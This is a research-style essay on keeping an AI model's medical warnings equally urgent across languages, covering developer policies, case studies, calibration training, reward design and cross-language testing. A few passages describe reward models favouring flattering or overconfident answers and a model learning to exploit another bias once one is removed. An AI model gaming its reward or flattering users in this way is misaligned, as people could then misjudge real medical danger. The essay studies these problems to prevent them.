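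An assistant should therefore probably keep the meaning of its warnings fixed where there is good evidence about how listeners interpret them, and translate plainly and closely where there isn't. It should probably also apply one threshold rule in every language, taking facts about local care into account.

### What the developers have promised

OpenAI has made the most specific promise about adapting to different countries. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) says that localization may affect ChatGPT's language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". It also reports that governments want more than systems translated into their languages, and describes a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses local curricula.

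This would forbid telling Hindi speakers that a headache is less dangerous than it is, but it less clearly forbids sending them to a different place for care. The threshold for action isn't a fact about the headache, so a model could arguably keep the promise as worded while sending English speakers to hospital and Hindi speakers to a clinic.

The fairness rule in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec requires the model to apply the same reasoning and standards in similar situations. In its example, two students, Mike and Maria, should get the same score for the same proof. Two neighbours with the same symptoms who write in different languages seem just as similar, so the rule seems to cover them too. Neither users nor developers can override it.

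OpenAI's other rules that matter for warnings have different levels of authority. Only an explicit instruction can override the rule against lying. The rules about expressing uncertainty are "guidelines", the weakest level, and context alone can override them. OpenAI says localization in its own products should never override anything above that level, except to comply with the law. In March 2026, it explained that tone and style can shift with the context, but truthfulness should not drift unless someone asks for it. These rules allow an assistant to adapt a warning's phrasing to the language while keeping its meaning fixed. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same localization principle, but does not require it.

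OpenAI's detailed advice on uncertainty is harder to reconcile with the evidence from other languages. Under the October 2025 version, the model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and be more explicit when the stakes are high. But by default it should use conversational phrases such as "I think" and "It might be", and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. The strength of phrases like "I think" varies between languages, while numbers vary least. The rule against percentages may apply only to the model's own doubts, in which case it could still quote a published figure of 3%, but a model could easily apply the rule too widely.

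OpenAI's guidance on caveats is also mixed. On medical topics, OpenAI asks for a concise disclaimer, a recommendation to seek professional help when appropriate, or both. Elsewhere in the same document, it tells the model to avoid excessive hedging and disclaimers. In response to user feedback, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to give fewer unnecessary caveats. If most of that feedback came from English speakers, the update might remove too many caveats in Turkish, where Schlicht and colleagues found that older models already tended to omit them.

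In one of OpenAI's examples, the user's language affects what the model includes in its answer. When a user who has said she is in the United States asks whether all lives matter, the model agrees and adds a note about the political history of the phrase. When someone asks the same question in Korean, it agrees and leaves the note out. It is sensible to guess from the language that the note isn't relevant, and a Korean speaker in Los Angeles loses little if the guess is wrong. But if the model used her language to guess what she needed to know in an emergency, a mistake could harm her much more.

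OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It removed most of the detailed style rules, and style should now depend more on users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new default of following relevant social norms.

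Other parts of the document count against reading the new default as permission to play down danger where that is customary. Mowshowitz found that the principles OpenAI describes as red lines, which include the limit on localization, were unchanged. 林 reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026) that the model should also stay objective unless someone explicitly asks for a particular viewpoint, and should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

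Anthropic's rule that Claude should refer people to emergency services when life is at risk would exclude the most extreme forms of full adaptation, but it would allow either fixed wording or fixed meaning.

### A Hindi speaker in San Francisco and an English speaker in Tokyo

Suppose the woman with the headache lives in San Francisco and writes in Hindi. With fixed wording, she gets a close translation of the advice her English-speaking neighbour would get. With fixed meaning, she gets the same advice in Hindi words that should sound equally serious to her. With full adaptation, the advice depends on which place the model adapts to. If it infers from her Hindi that she is in India, it will hardly ever send her to the emergency room.

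Wong proposes telling the model where the patient is. This is easy and would help, but the model would still treat neighbours who speak different languages differently. Even when given a location in the United States, it recommended the emergency room much more often in Hindi than in English. The developer would also have to write down the threshold for recommending emergency care.

She would have trouble noticing a wrong assumption, because the model never mentioned location in its written reasons. OpenAI offers a good remedy in a much less serious example. When someone asks about colleges in Rochester, the model answers for Rochester, New York, and invites the user to correct it if they meant another Rochester. An assistant could do the same here by stating which country's health system it has in mind. If minutes mattered, it should first tell her to call an ambulance, then ask where she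 is.

The same tendency causes the opposite error for an English speaker in Tokyo, to whom the model recommends the emergency room more often than it would if it had her location. A developer therefore can't fix both errors by making the assistant more cautious in every language.

Japanese norms may not fully suit her either. Her Japanese neighbour can phone a few clinics to find one that will see him today, but if she can't speak Japanese, a large hospital may be her quickest route to a doctor. The assistant could give her a quicker option by finding an open clinic and writing a short note in Japanese about her symptoms, which would help her more than adjusting its tone.

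Fixed meaning is hard to apply here because English speakers don't share one norm for how alarming a warning should sound. The English speaker could be from Texas, Lagos or Singapore. The Hindi speaker may have lived in California for twenty years and respond to warnings much as her neighbours do, so a survey of people in Delhi might not predict her reaction. Without better information, the assistant should give both women the figure, the reason and a clear instruction.

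### Someone writing in a second language

A woman from Beijing who lives in London might describe her headache in imperfect English. An assistant following a fixed-meaning policy based on surveys of native speakers could choose idiomatic English that she misunderstands. A British reader may know that "You might want to get that looked at" can be serious advice, but she may reasonably take it as optional. If she learned "likely" as a translation of *keneng*, she may also think it means an even chance. Direct evidence on second-language readers mostly concerns single signal words, which non-native speakers ranked in the usual order but sometimes didn't know. Plain, literal wording is probably safest for her, which is a point in favour of fixed wording.

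It would be risky for the assistant to guess her first language from her mistakes and adjust for it. OpenAI advises against a milder form of this guessing. It says that when a user in traditional dress asks for dinner recipes, the model should ask what the user likes instead of inferring a cuisine from the clothes. Offering to continue in another language is different because she decides which one, if any. She may prefer English because she learned the medical terms in it, or because her family reads her phone.

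If a user switches to Chinese, the advice should stay the same. OpenAI already has a similar rule for voice conversations, under which a request to change language should not otherwise change the content. Bilingual users are perhaps the clearest case against letting language set the threshold for urgent advice. In Wong's experiment, someone who asked in both Japanese and English could have been told to see a doctor in one language and to go to the emergency room in the other, even though her symptoms, address and insurance were the same.

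### A family that wants a diagnosis softened

Suppose a man asks the assistant to translate his mother's hospital letter but leave out that her cancer is incurable. He explains that in his family, relatives take on bad news so that the patient doesn't have to. Under fixed wording, the assistant would translate the letter literally. Under fixed meaning, it could use gentler words as long as she still understood the prognosis. Under full adaptation, it could leave the prognosis out, and might do so without being asked if it had learned that such families expect it.

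OpenAI's October 2025 rules forbid the model from softening the truth on its own initiative, even with a white lie that would make someone feel better. In OpenAI's example, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, and the model may not assure him that she will. A family's language or nationality can't change this, because only an explicit instruction can override the rule.

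But the son has given an explicit instruction, so the assistant might be allowed to follow it, though OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. The rule protects third parties by default but lets the user override that protection, which seems a weakness when the third party is the patient. The son may be wrong about what his mother wants. If she later asks the assistant whether she will recover, his instruction is a poor reason to mislead her.

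She may prefer not to know, and honesty doesn't require the assistant to insist. It could ask how much detail she wants, or whether she would like her son to hear the prognosis first. A defender of full adaptation might object that asking already favours cultures in which patients decide for themselves, and that the question alone could frighten her. This objection has some merit, though the question would be less frightening if the assistant asked it routinely, before there was any bad news.

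The harm done by softening a cancer patient's prognosis also depends on what she could do with the information. If none of her decisions this month depend on how long she is likely to live, she loses little by hearing the prognosis gradually or not at all. If she is choosing between more chemotherapy and going home, she needs to know what the treatment can achieve. Even if she has asked not to hear the prognosis, the assistant should still tell her plainly to contact the hospital at once if she gets a fever during chemotherapy, because she can act on that danger.

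## How could calibrated urgency be trained?

To make a warning mean the same thing in every language, an assistant needs to choose words by how urgent they sound to speakers of each language. No published method seems to train a model to do this. Researchers have separately trained models to sound only as confident as they should, mostly in English, and to write warnings in several languages.

Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026), in *CrisiLangs*, come closest to training calibrated urgency. They took 1,000 English warnings about events such as explosions, fires and tornadoes, and had one native speaker per language translate and adapt them into Italian, Bulgarian, German and Greek. They then trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on all five languages together. After training, its warnings were closer to the reference versions in every language. But the training had no target for urgency,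 so if a translator's Greek sounded milder than the English, the model learned the milder wording.

### Four steps from the risk to the wording

A developer could build on this and related work with a procedure in four steps.

1. Estimate the risk from the facts in the message, whatever language it is in.
2. Choose the action by applying one written rule to that estimate and to the location and circumstances the user has stated.
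3. Set a target for perceived urgency.
4. Choose the words that come closest to that target in the user's language.

Language affects only the last step. A model trained on whole answers could easily learn to recommend a clinic because a message is in Hindi, as the model in Wong's headache experiment seems to have done. Bui and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume, without proof, that a medical question should get the same answer in every language. With separate steps, a developer needs that assumption only for the risk estimate and the rule, and the recommended action can still vary with the care available.

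The target in the third step could come from clinicians, who would rate a set of cases from 0 (no need to act) to 10 (act this minute). A model could then learn to predict their average rating for a new case. The target for the woman with the headache would be the same in Japanese as in English if she could reach the same care.

### Choosing the phrase

The fourth step can be written as a formula. Let U(l, w) be the average urgency that listeners in language l perceive in phrase w, and let u be the target. The assistant should pick

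w* = the phrase w that makes |U(l, w) − u| smallest.

The ratings in this table are invented. All three phrases recommend the same action, so choosing among them changes only the strength of the advice.

| English phrase | Invented rating | Spanish phrase | Invented rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| It might be worth seeing a doctor today | 3.5 | Quizá convenga que vea a un médico hoy | 2.5 |
| You should see a doctor today | 6.0 | Debería ver a un médico hoy | 4.8 |
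| You need to see a doctor today | 8.0 | Tiene que ver a un médico hoy | 6.3 |

Suppose the target is 6. In English, the three phrases are 2.5, 0 and 2.0 points away from it, so the assistant writes "You should". In Spanish, they are 3.5, 1.2 and 0.3 points away, so it writes *Tiene que*, the literal equivalent of "You need to". With fixed wording, it would have used *Debería* and sounded 1.2 points too mild.

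If the target is 8, no Spanish phrase in the table is strong enough. The assistant would have to add a reason or a deadline, or the developer would have to find and test more phrases.

The formula also ignores disagreement among listeners. If their ratings of a phrase have a standard deviation of s, the average squared distance between a listener's rating and the target is

(U(l, w) − u)² + s².

Suppose s is 2.5 for *Tiene que*, because some people find it bossy and others find it normal, and 1.5 for *Debería*. With a target of 6, *Tiene que* scores 0.09 + 6.25 = 6.34 and *Debería* scores 1.44 + 2.25 = 3.69. The milder phrase is now the better choice, although its average is further from the target. A developer who wants to avoid badly misleading anyone should use this version of the score.

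*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) describes a related method, which maps the certainty phrases that radiologists use to phrases that would be better calibrated. The maps for different conditions and settings followed a similar pattern but differed in detail. These maps correct errors in how speakers use phrases, while the formula above corrects for how listeners interpret them.

The hard part is estimating U for any sentence an assistant might write. The phrase-to-probability tool by Terranova and colleagues suggests a way to do this from a limited set of ratings. But they consider their dataset small for training a model, and it covers how sure an AI sounds, not how urgent a warning sounds.

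### Training the estimate

Well-chosen words help only if the estimate behind them is good. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports an experiment in which researchers hedged all the wrong answers and no others. People's acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for correct ones. When the AI decided where to hedge, only 69% of its hedges fell on wrong answers. Acceptance of the correct answers it hedged fell from 87% to 49%, though there were too few of these answers to rule out chance. People could similarly dismiss a warning about a real danger if the assistant sounds unsure.

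Ordinary training can make estimates worse. Developers often reward a model only for correct answers, which encourages it to guess when it is uncertain (*Reaching Beyond the Mode*, 2026). In the headache example, a model could say "no tumour" every time and be right in 97% of cases without learning to say that the chance of a tumour is 3%.

A proper scoring rule fixes this by giving the best average score to a model that states the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is a penalty of (q − a)², where q is the stated probability and a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the average penalty is

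(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on what the model states, so the penalty is smallest when q equals p.

Several recent methods use such rules. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines one with the usual reward for correct answers. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts the Brier score to the confidence levels a model puts into words, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score. These methods train a model's confidence in its own answers, but the same mathematics would work for the risk of an illness if the developer had records of what patients turned out to have.

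The choice of scoring rule matters for rare dangers. If the true chance is 3%, the Brier score penalizes "0.1%" as much as "5.9%", because both are off by 2.9 percentage points. The logarithmic score penalizes "0.1%" about eight times as much. Since underestimating the chance of a brain tumour is usually worse than slightly overestimating it, the logarithmic score seems better suited to warnings.

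A developer may also be able to make a model's stated confidence more accurate without retraining the whole model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to detect a model's internal estimate of its accuracy and steer its stated confidence to match. The method reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven, but it requires access to the model's internals and can't help if the internal estimate is wrong.

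### Rewarding what the listener understands

Unlike scoring the model's own number, two methods from 2024 take the listener into account. They provide most of what a developer would need for the fourth step.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if people can make calibrated forecasts after reading its text. They first taught Llama 2 7B to express confidence at all. They sampled many answers to the same request, had another model merge them into one paragraph that stated each claim more or less firmly depending on how often it appeared, and trained Llama on the results. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from a score. A reader saw each paragraph and assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward was

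log(probability that the reader gave to the correct answer).

Band and colleagues trained models to simulate human readers because using people during training would have been too slow. The model that wrote the answers became much better calibrated than versions trained only to be factual, and was about as accurate or more so. These results held when people read the final answers. Although the model was trained on English trivia, simulated readers also made better-calibrated forecasts from its answers to biomedical questions.

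This reward is close to a fixed-meaning policy, because the model can use any words that give the reader the right belief. Accurate beliefs don't guarantee enough urgency, so the developer could also have readers rate each warning's urgency as r, and use −(r − u)² as the reward. On average, this favours the same phrases as the version of the formula that allows for disagreement.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, reward the listener's decision instead of her forecast. They had a model answer trivia questions ten times each. Another model played a listener and judged from the phrasing, with the answer itself blanked out, whether to accept each reply. They ranked the outcomes and trained the first model to prefer replies that led to better ones:

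| Outcome | Rank |
|---|---|
| Listener accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one | Best |
| Listener rejects a correct answer | Worse |
| Listener accepts a wrong answer | Worst |

In a test with people, participants accepted 17 wrong answers after the training, down from 32, and almost the same number of correct answers (30, down from 31). Only five people took part, and they judged fewer than 80 answers from each version of the model. The training also made some answers ruder. One gave the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor and added "Duh."

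Developers shouldn't copy this ranking for warnings, because a listener who rejects a correct warning may die, while one who accepts a needless warning usually loses only an evening. The ranking does make sense for reassurance, because a listener who accepts a wrong "you'll be fine" may stay home with a dangerous illness.

Most of the successors mentioned above train the confidence that a model states, without a listener. *LoVeC* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train stated confidence, but in long answers. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, include a listener again and use real people's decisions. They showed volunteers short texts with AI-written hints about what to look for, and asked whether a person or an AI had written each text. They used 21,263 decisions to build a simulator that predicts how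 people will decide after reading a hint, then trained a model to write hints that should lead to correct decisions.

In a new experiment, people using these hints were right 63.8% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the hints in the original data. Shu and colleagues' method beat every alternative by at least eight percentage points, including one based on a language model's guesses about what people would decide. That last comparison is a reason to be cautious about using simulated listeners in Hindi or Yoruba, although people may be easier to simulate on other tasks.

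However, real decisions are expensive to collect, and twenty languages would need more than 425,000 of them at the same rate per language. Even with the amount collected in English, the simulator picked the more helpful of two hints only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Carrying the training into other languages

Training mostly in English would be much cheaper, but it can have harmful effects in other languages. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of requests and good responses. They tuned three small open models on data from languages with plenty of text, then tested them on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, the models became more confident but no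 more accurate.

The effect was largest for Google's Gemma 2 2B. After tuning on one dataset, the average gap between its confidence and accuracy across all 42 languages rose from 5 percentage points to 32. Huang and colleagues then used label smoothing. They trained the model to put about 90% of its probability, rather than all of it, on the next word in the example and to spread the rest evenly over every possible word. The gap fell to 4 points, and accuracy barely changed (37.2% without smoothing and 37.0% with it). The other models improved less.

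Label smoothing is attractive for small languages because it needs no data from them. But Huang and colleagues measured the models' internal probabilities, and a model can improve on those and still write "definitely" too often.

Miscalibration also affects the second step of the procedure. A rule that recommends going to an emergency room when the model's estimated risk exceeds 2% treats two languages alike only if a 2% estimate corresponds to the same actual risk in both. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that a single confidence threshold works better in some languages than in others, and that translating the inputs reduces the gaps. It also cites studies that corrected a model's probabilities with small sets of translated examples.

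*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that skills learned from English training carry over less well to languages distant from English with little text, but that a small amount of multilingual data helps. Some data in each language therefore seems worth collecting.

Even then, a change that helps in one language can hurt in another. Gonella and colleagues trained a second version of their model with official safety guidelines in the prompt. The Greek evaluator found its warnings clearer and better at conveying urgency, but the Bulgarian evaluator rejected every candidate message for 13 of the 50 events because of errors in the text. Automatic scores, which measured similarity to the translators' messages, did not reveal the problem because they were close for the two Bulgarian versions. With one evaluator per language, the Greek preference may be a matter of taste,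 but the unusable Bulgarian warnings are a more serious problem.

Training labels can also depend on English wording. The women's health model that called nearly every French and Arabic case routine learned to do so from labels set by a keyword rule. *HerHealthEval* reports that the researchers used English keywords to decide which cases needed a doctor, then applied the same rule to translated text. Most of the translated cases lacked the English words, so the rule labeled them "routine". The researchers fixed this by setting each label once, from the English original, and copying it to the translations. Developers can avoid this mistake by estimating the risk once per case, before any translation.

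### What raters and rewards can teach by accident

Human preferences are a poor substitute for a measured urgency target. Developers often use them to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the assistant to score well on it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models became 22.6% less accurate, on average, at picking correct answers when those answers contained a hedge. This bias seems to come from people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which raters disliked expressions of uncertainty and noticed fewer mistakes in assertive text.

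Raters also like comforting answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did. The preferences for confidence and comfort could distort warnings in opposite directions. Raters who want confidence would prefer "You need to go now" to "There's a small chance that this is serious", while raters who want comfort would prefer "I'm sure it's nothing". If raters in one country care more about comfort and those in another care more about confidence, the model could learn to express different levels of urgency for the same risk.

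Developers can correct a known bias in a reward model, and *One Bias After Another* describes a method that greatly reduced the penalty for uncertainty. But *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that removing one bias can lead a model to exploit another. For instance, a model that is no longer rewarded for sounding sure might learn to write longer answers instead.

Rewarding compliance would be worse. Of the two headache warnings compared earlier, a reward for visits to the doctor favours the exaggerated one, which leads people to put the chance of a tumour at 20% instead of 3%. Band and colleagues' reward favours the accurate one. If the true chance is 3%, the average scores are

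Accurate warning: 0.03 × log 0.03 + 0.97 × log 0.97 = −0.13

Exaggerated warning: 0.03 × log 0.20 + 0.97 × log 0.80 = −0.26

A developer worried about manipulation can therefore build much of the protection into the reward, but that protection is only as good as the risk estimates and the simulated readers.

Small languages also have a shortage of raters. Suppose two phrases truly differ by 1 point in urgency, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2. If ten different people rate each phrase, the averages will come out in the wrong order about 13% of the time. With 100 people per phrase, this would almost never happen. Training makes such errors more harmful because the model tries thousands of phrases and can settle on those that a few raters misjudged.

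A developer with few raters could start from the average for related languages and move only part of the way towards the new ratings. If n people rate a phrase, individual ratings have a standard deviation of s, and related languages typically differ by t, a reasonable fraction to move is

n / (n + s²/t²).

With ten raters, s = 2 and t = 0.5, this is 10/26, or about 38%. It protects against chance errors, but it would also hide much of the difference in a language that really is unusual.

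### Cheaper remedies

Much of this training may be unnecessary if the assistant relies less on words whose strength varies. Developers can already make four changes through instructions to the model or the design of the app.

| Change | Problem it reduces | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ask where the user is | Advice meant for another country | Wording that sounds too mild or too strong |
| Add a number | Different readings of "unlikely" | A wrong estimate, or a reader who isn't moved by 3% |
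| Add a deadline | Different readings of "soon" and "urgent" | A deadline that the user can't meet |
| State the action in plain words | Polite advice that sounds optional | An action that doesn't suit the user |

Asking for the location is the most important change when the model would otherwise guess the country, though naming the United States did not make Wong's model treat all languages alike. To ask, the model must first notice that information is missing. In *HerHealthEval*, the original model recognized 86% of deliberately vague English messages, but only 4% after training on English health data. Giving it four times as many vague examples did not help. A developer who trains a model for urgency should check that it still asks questions, or have the app ask for the location.

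A number is most useful when it comes from published research on similar patients. A deadline doesn't need such a figure and is easy to translate. "Before six this evening" is probably safer than "immediately", which Ticona and Anastasopoulos suspect sometimes loses its force in translation. People in different countries will agree on what time is meant, but nobody seems to have tested whether they take deadlines equally seriously.

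Telling the model to sound more urgent is less promising than telling it to include a deadline, because a developer can check whether a warning includes one. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 30 models and found that prompting for a particular attitude raised the models' stated confidence without bringing it closer to their internal confidence.

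The advice suggested earlier for the woman with the headache (a 3% chance, an eye check tomorrow, and the emergency room if her sight gets worse) contains a number, a deadline and plain actions, so most of it should keep its meaning in translation without anyone rating how urgent it sounds. A developer could then use raters only for sentences that can't be made so concrete, such as a warning about a danger with no known probability and no clear deadline.

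## How can an assistant's urgency be tested across languages?

Developers need to check that an assistant's warnings work in every language, whether they train it for calibrated urgency or just tell it to include numbers and deadlines. They can easily collect the assistant's answers, but finding out whether those answers sound equally urgent to people in different countries is much harder. The automatic checks now in use mostly don't measure this.

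### A test that a small team could run

A team would need access to the assistant, a few clinicians and some native speakers of each language. It could begin by writing scenarios at five levels of danger, such as these:

| Level | Scenario | Action the clinicians might choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A paper cut that has stopped bleeding | None |
| 2 | A runny nose and a mild sore throat for two days | Rest at home |
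| 3 | A mole that has slowly changed shape | See a doctor within two weeks |
| 4 | Pain when urinating, with a fever and back pain | See a doctor today |
| 5 | Crushing chest pain with sweating | Call an ambulance |

Clinicians choose the right action for each scenario before anyone sees the assistant's answers. Where care differs between countries, clinicians from each country choose for their own. Native speakers write each scenario in their language, and others check that all the versions describe the same symptoms.

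The assistant then gets every scenario in every language, both with no location and with each of several stated locations. For example, three languages (English, Hindi and Japanese) and four location settings (none, the United States, India and Japan) give 12 versions of each scenario. A difference in advice between English and Japanese messages from Tokyo comes from the language, and a difference between Japanese messages from Tokyo and San Francisco comes from the location.

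The team should score the risk estimate, the recommended action and the perceived urgency separately. For the estimate, it can ask the assistant how many of 1,000 people who sent the same message would need emergency treatment. The answer measures likelihood better than a severity score would. The team should ask this in a separate conversation, because producing an estimate could change the assistant's advice.

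To test which action the assistant recommends, it should be asked to answer in ordinary prose, as it would for a user, because the answer format can change the result. Two people who don't know the original language then sort the advice by where and how soon the patient should seek care. To test perceived urgency, native speakers read the original answers and rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they would feel they must act now. Comparing only answers that recommend the same action shows the effect of the wording.

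### What to measure

Two of the measures concern the action:

missed emergency rate = emergencies given less urgent advice than they need / all emergencies

needless alarm rate = non-emergencies sent to emergency care / all non-emergencies

The false alarm ratio that users experience depends on how common emergencies are, as well as on the needless alarm rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages describe emergencies, and the assistant sends 48 of those and 10% of the rest to emergency care. Then 95 of its 143 alarms are needless, a false alarm ratio of 66%.

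Another measure is how well the assistant ranks warnings by urgency. The team takes every pair of scenarios at different levels of danger and counts how often the more dangerous one gets the higher urgency rating. A perfect assistant would score 100%, and guessing would score 50%. But an assistant could score 100% in both English and Hindi even if every Hindi warning sounded milder than its English equivalent.

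To compare urgency between languages at equal risk, the team subtracts the average English rating from the average Hindi rating for each scenario. It should report the gap for each level of danger, because an overall average can hide serious problems. If Hindi warnings sound one point milder than English ones in emergencies and one point stronger for trivial complaints, the overall gap could be zero. Even a zero gap at every level would show only that the languages match, since the assistant could be equally wrong in both.

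### How many answers are enough?

Assistants can answer the same message differently each time, so the team has to run each one repeatedly, in a new conversation every time. Suppose the true emergency-room rate is 30% in English and 20% in Chinese. The usual formula for the number of runs needed in each language is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.2,

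n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290.

With 30 runs per language, Wong's headache experiment had only about a 15% chance of detecting a gap the size of the one between English and Chinese. Wong puts the plausible range at 16.7% to 47.9% for English and 9.5% to 37.3% for Chinese, so the two rates could easily be equal. The sample was large enough to distinguish the 30% rate in English from the 0% rate in Hindi and Japanese.

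These 290 runs would tell the team about one headache and nothing about chest pain. Suppose the gap between the languages varies from scenario to scenario with a standard deviation of τ. With k scenarios and m runs of each per language, the standard error of the average gap is roughly

√(τ² / k + 0.37 / (k × m)).

If τ is 15 percentage points, 290 runs per language give these results:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error of the average gap |
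|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 15.4 points |
| 29 | 10 | 4.5 points |
| 290 | 1 | 3.7 points |

If a test uses only one scenario, repeating it can't bring the error below 15 points. About 26 runs of each of 29 scenarios would be enough to detect a 10-point gap 80% of the time.

Test scenarios should leave room for the assistant's urgency to vary. In a pilot with abdominal pain, Wong got an emergency-room recommendation every time, so the scenario couldn't show any difference between patients. Levels 1 and 5 are useful for finding needless alarms and missed emergencies, but most runs should use the levels between them.

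The team should also check whether the gap goes the same way in most scenarios. Wong compared six pairs of rich and poor American postcodes. Overall, GPT-5.4-mini sent patients from the poorer postcodes to the emergency room 2.0 points more often, which was barely statistically significant, but the gap went that way in only two of the six pairs. Wong reasonably didn't count this as a reliable effect.

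Testing many languages also creates false findings. Six languages make 15 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce 0.75 false differences on average even if the assistant treated every language alike. The team can choose a few comparisons in advance or use a stricter test, such as dividing the 5% among all 15 pairs, which raises the number of runs needed from 290 to about 530.

### Why a 7 in one country may not equal a 7 in another

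Counting recommendations is fairly objective, but perceived urgency depends on ratings, and people use rating scales differently. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. The Indian state of Kerala had the country's highest literacy and longevity, but its people reported by far the most illness. People in Bihar, who had poor medical care and shorter lives, reported the least, so Bihar would have seemed healthier based on these reports alone.

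Such differences can be large. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* (Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues, 2013) analysed survey ratings from people aged 50 and over at sites in eight African and Asian countries. Respondents rated how much difficulty a described person had in moving around, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The average rating for one description was 3.33 at the Indonesian site and 4.12 at the Bangladeshi one. This 0.79-point gap is more than twice the difference between the urgency ratings of the Spanish words *aviso* and *alerta*, which were also given on a five-point scale.

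A team can check whether raters tend to give high ratings or choose the ends of the scale. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) does this by comparing people's average ratings and their shares of 1s and 5s. It also rescales each person's ratings by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the standard deviation. But rescaling would be a mistake for the main comparison, because it would remove the difference the team was looking for if all the Spanish warnings sounded milder than the English ones.

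### Vignettes, bilingual raters and choices

King and colleagues' remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person that everyone rates on the same scale. Their ratings show how each person uses the scale. For urgency, a vignette might describe a man who smells gas in his kitchen, and raters would say how urgently he needs to act.

Suppose a Japanese rater scores three vignettes 2, 4 and 7 for urgency, and the assistant's warning 5. A Brazilian rater scores the same vignettes 4, 6 and 9, and the warning 7. Their scores for the warning differ by two points, but both placed it between the second and third vignettes, so it probably sounded about equally urgent to them. For a five-point scale, *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* used four vignettes, one between each pair of neighbouring answers.

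King and colleagues explain that the method needs two assumptions. The first is that each person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes and for the thing being measured. This could fail because a vignette describes a situation, such as a man smelling gas, while a warning is a piece of text, and people may rate the two differently. The second is that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way. This could easily fail for urgency, because a small fire is more urgent in a wooden house an hour from the fire station than in a concrete one next door to it, and people may picture different houses.

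When Hirve and colleagues tested these assumptions, both failed between countries, and they concluded that they couldn't use the vignettes to correct the ratings. Partly because the assumptions so often fail, Hu, Lee and colleagues tried pictures in place of text in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (2022). The order in which people rank the vignettes seems more robust. At all eight of Hirve and colleagues' sites, people put the mobility vignettes in the right order on average, even though their ratings differed.

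Bilingual raters avoid much of this problem, because a person who gives high ratings in one language probably does so in the other. The test also needs fewer of them. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 2, and each person's ratings in the two languages have a correlation of 0.6. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 25 bilinguals, compared with 63 people per language if different people rated each. Half the bilinguals should begin in each language, and none should see the same scenario twice, because they may repeat their first rating.

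But bilinguals may not hear warnings as other speakers of their first language do, so the measured gap could be too small.

People's choices can show what a warning leads them to do and, in a well-designed experiment, how much risk they heard in it. Participants could start with $10, read a warning that they may lose it, and say how much they would pay for protection. In other rounds, they would be told the chance of loss as a number. If a woman would pay 70 cents both after reading the warning and when told that the chance is 7%, the warning conveyed about a 7% chance to her. Because each person is compared with herself, differences between people in wealth or caution mostly cancel out.

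The obvious weakness is that losing $10 is very different from losing your sight. The best compromise seems to be using bilinguals for the main comparison and checking the results with choices on a smaller sample. Vignettes would still help show whether the groups use the scale differently.

### The weather service's translation programme

The US National Weather Service already checks translated warnings on a large scale. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes its AI translation programme, which began in 2021 and uses software from the company LILT. In a nine-month pilot, bilingual forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, corrected the AI's drafts, and the system learned from their corrections. By 2023, translating a hurricane advisory took five to seven minutes, down from 45 or more.

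The programme has expanded quickly. Its developers report in *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* that 31 offices now deliver warnings in up to 12 languages. The service also translated safety materials for the 2026 World Cup.

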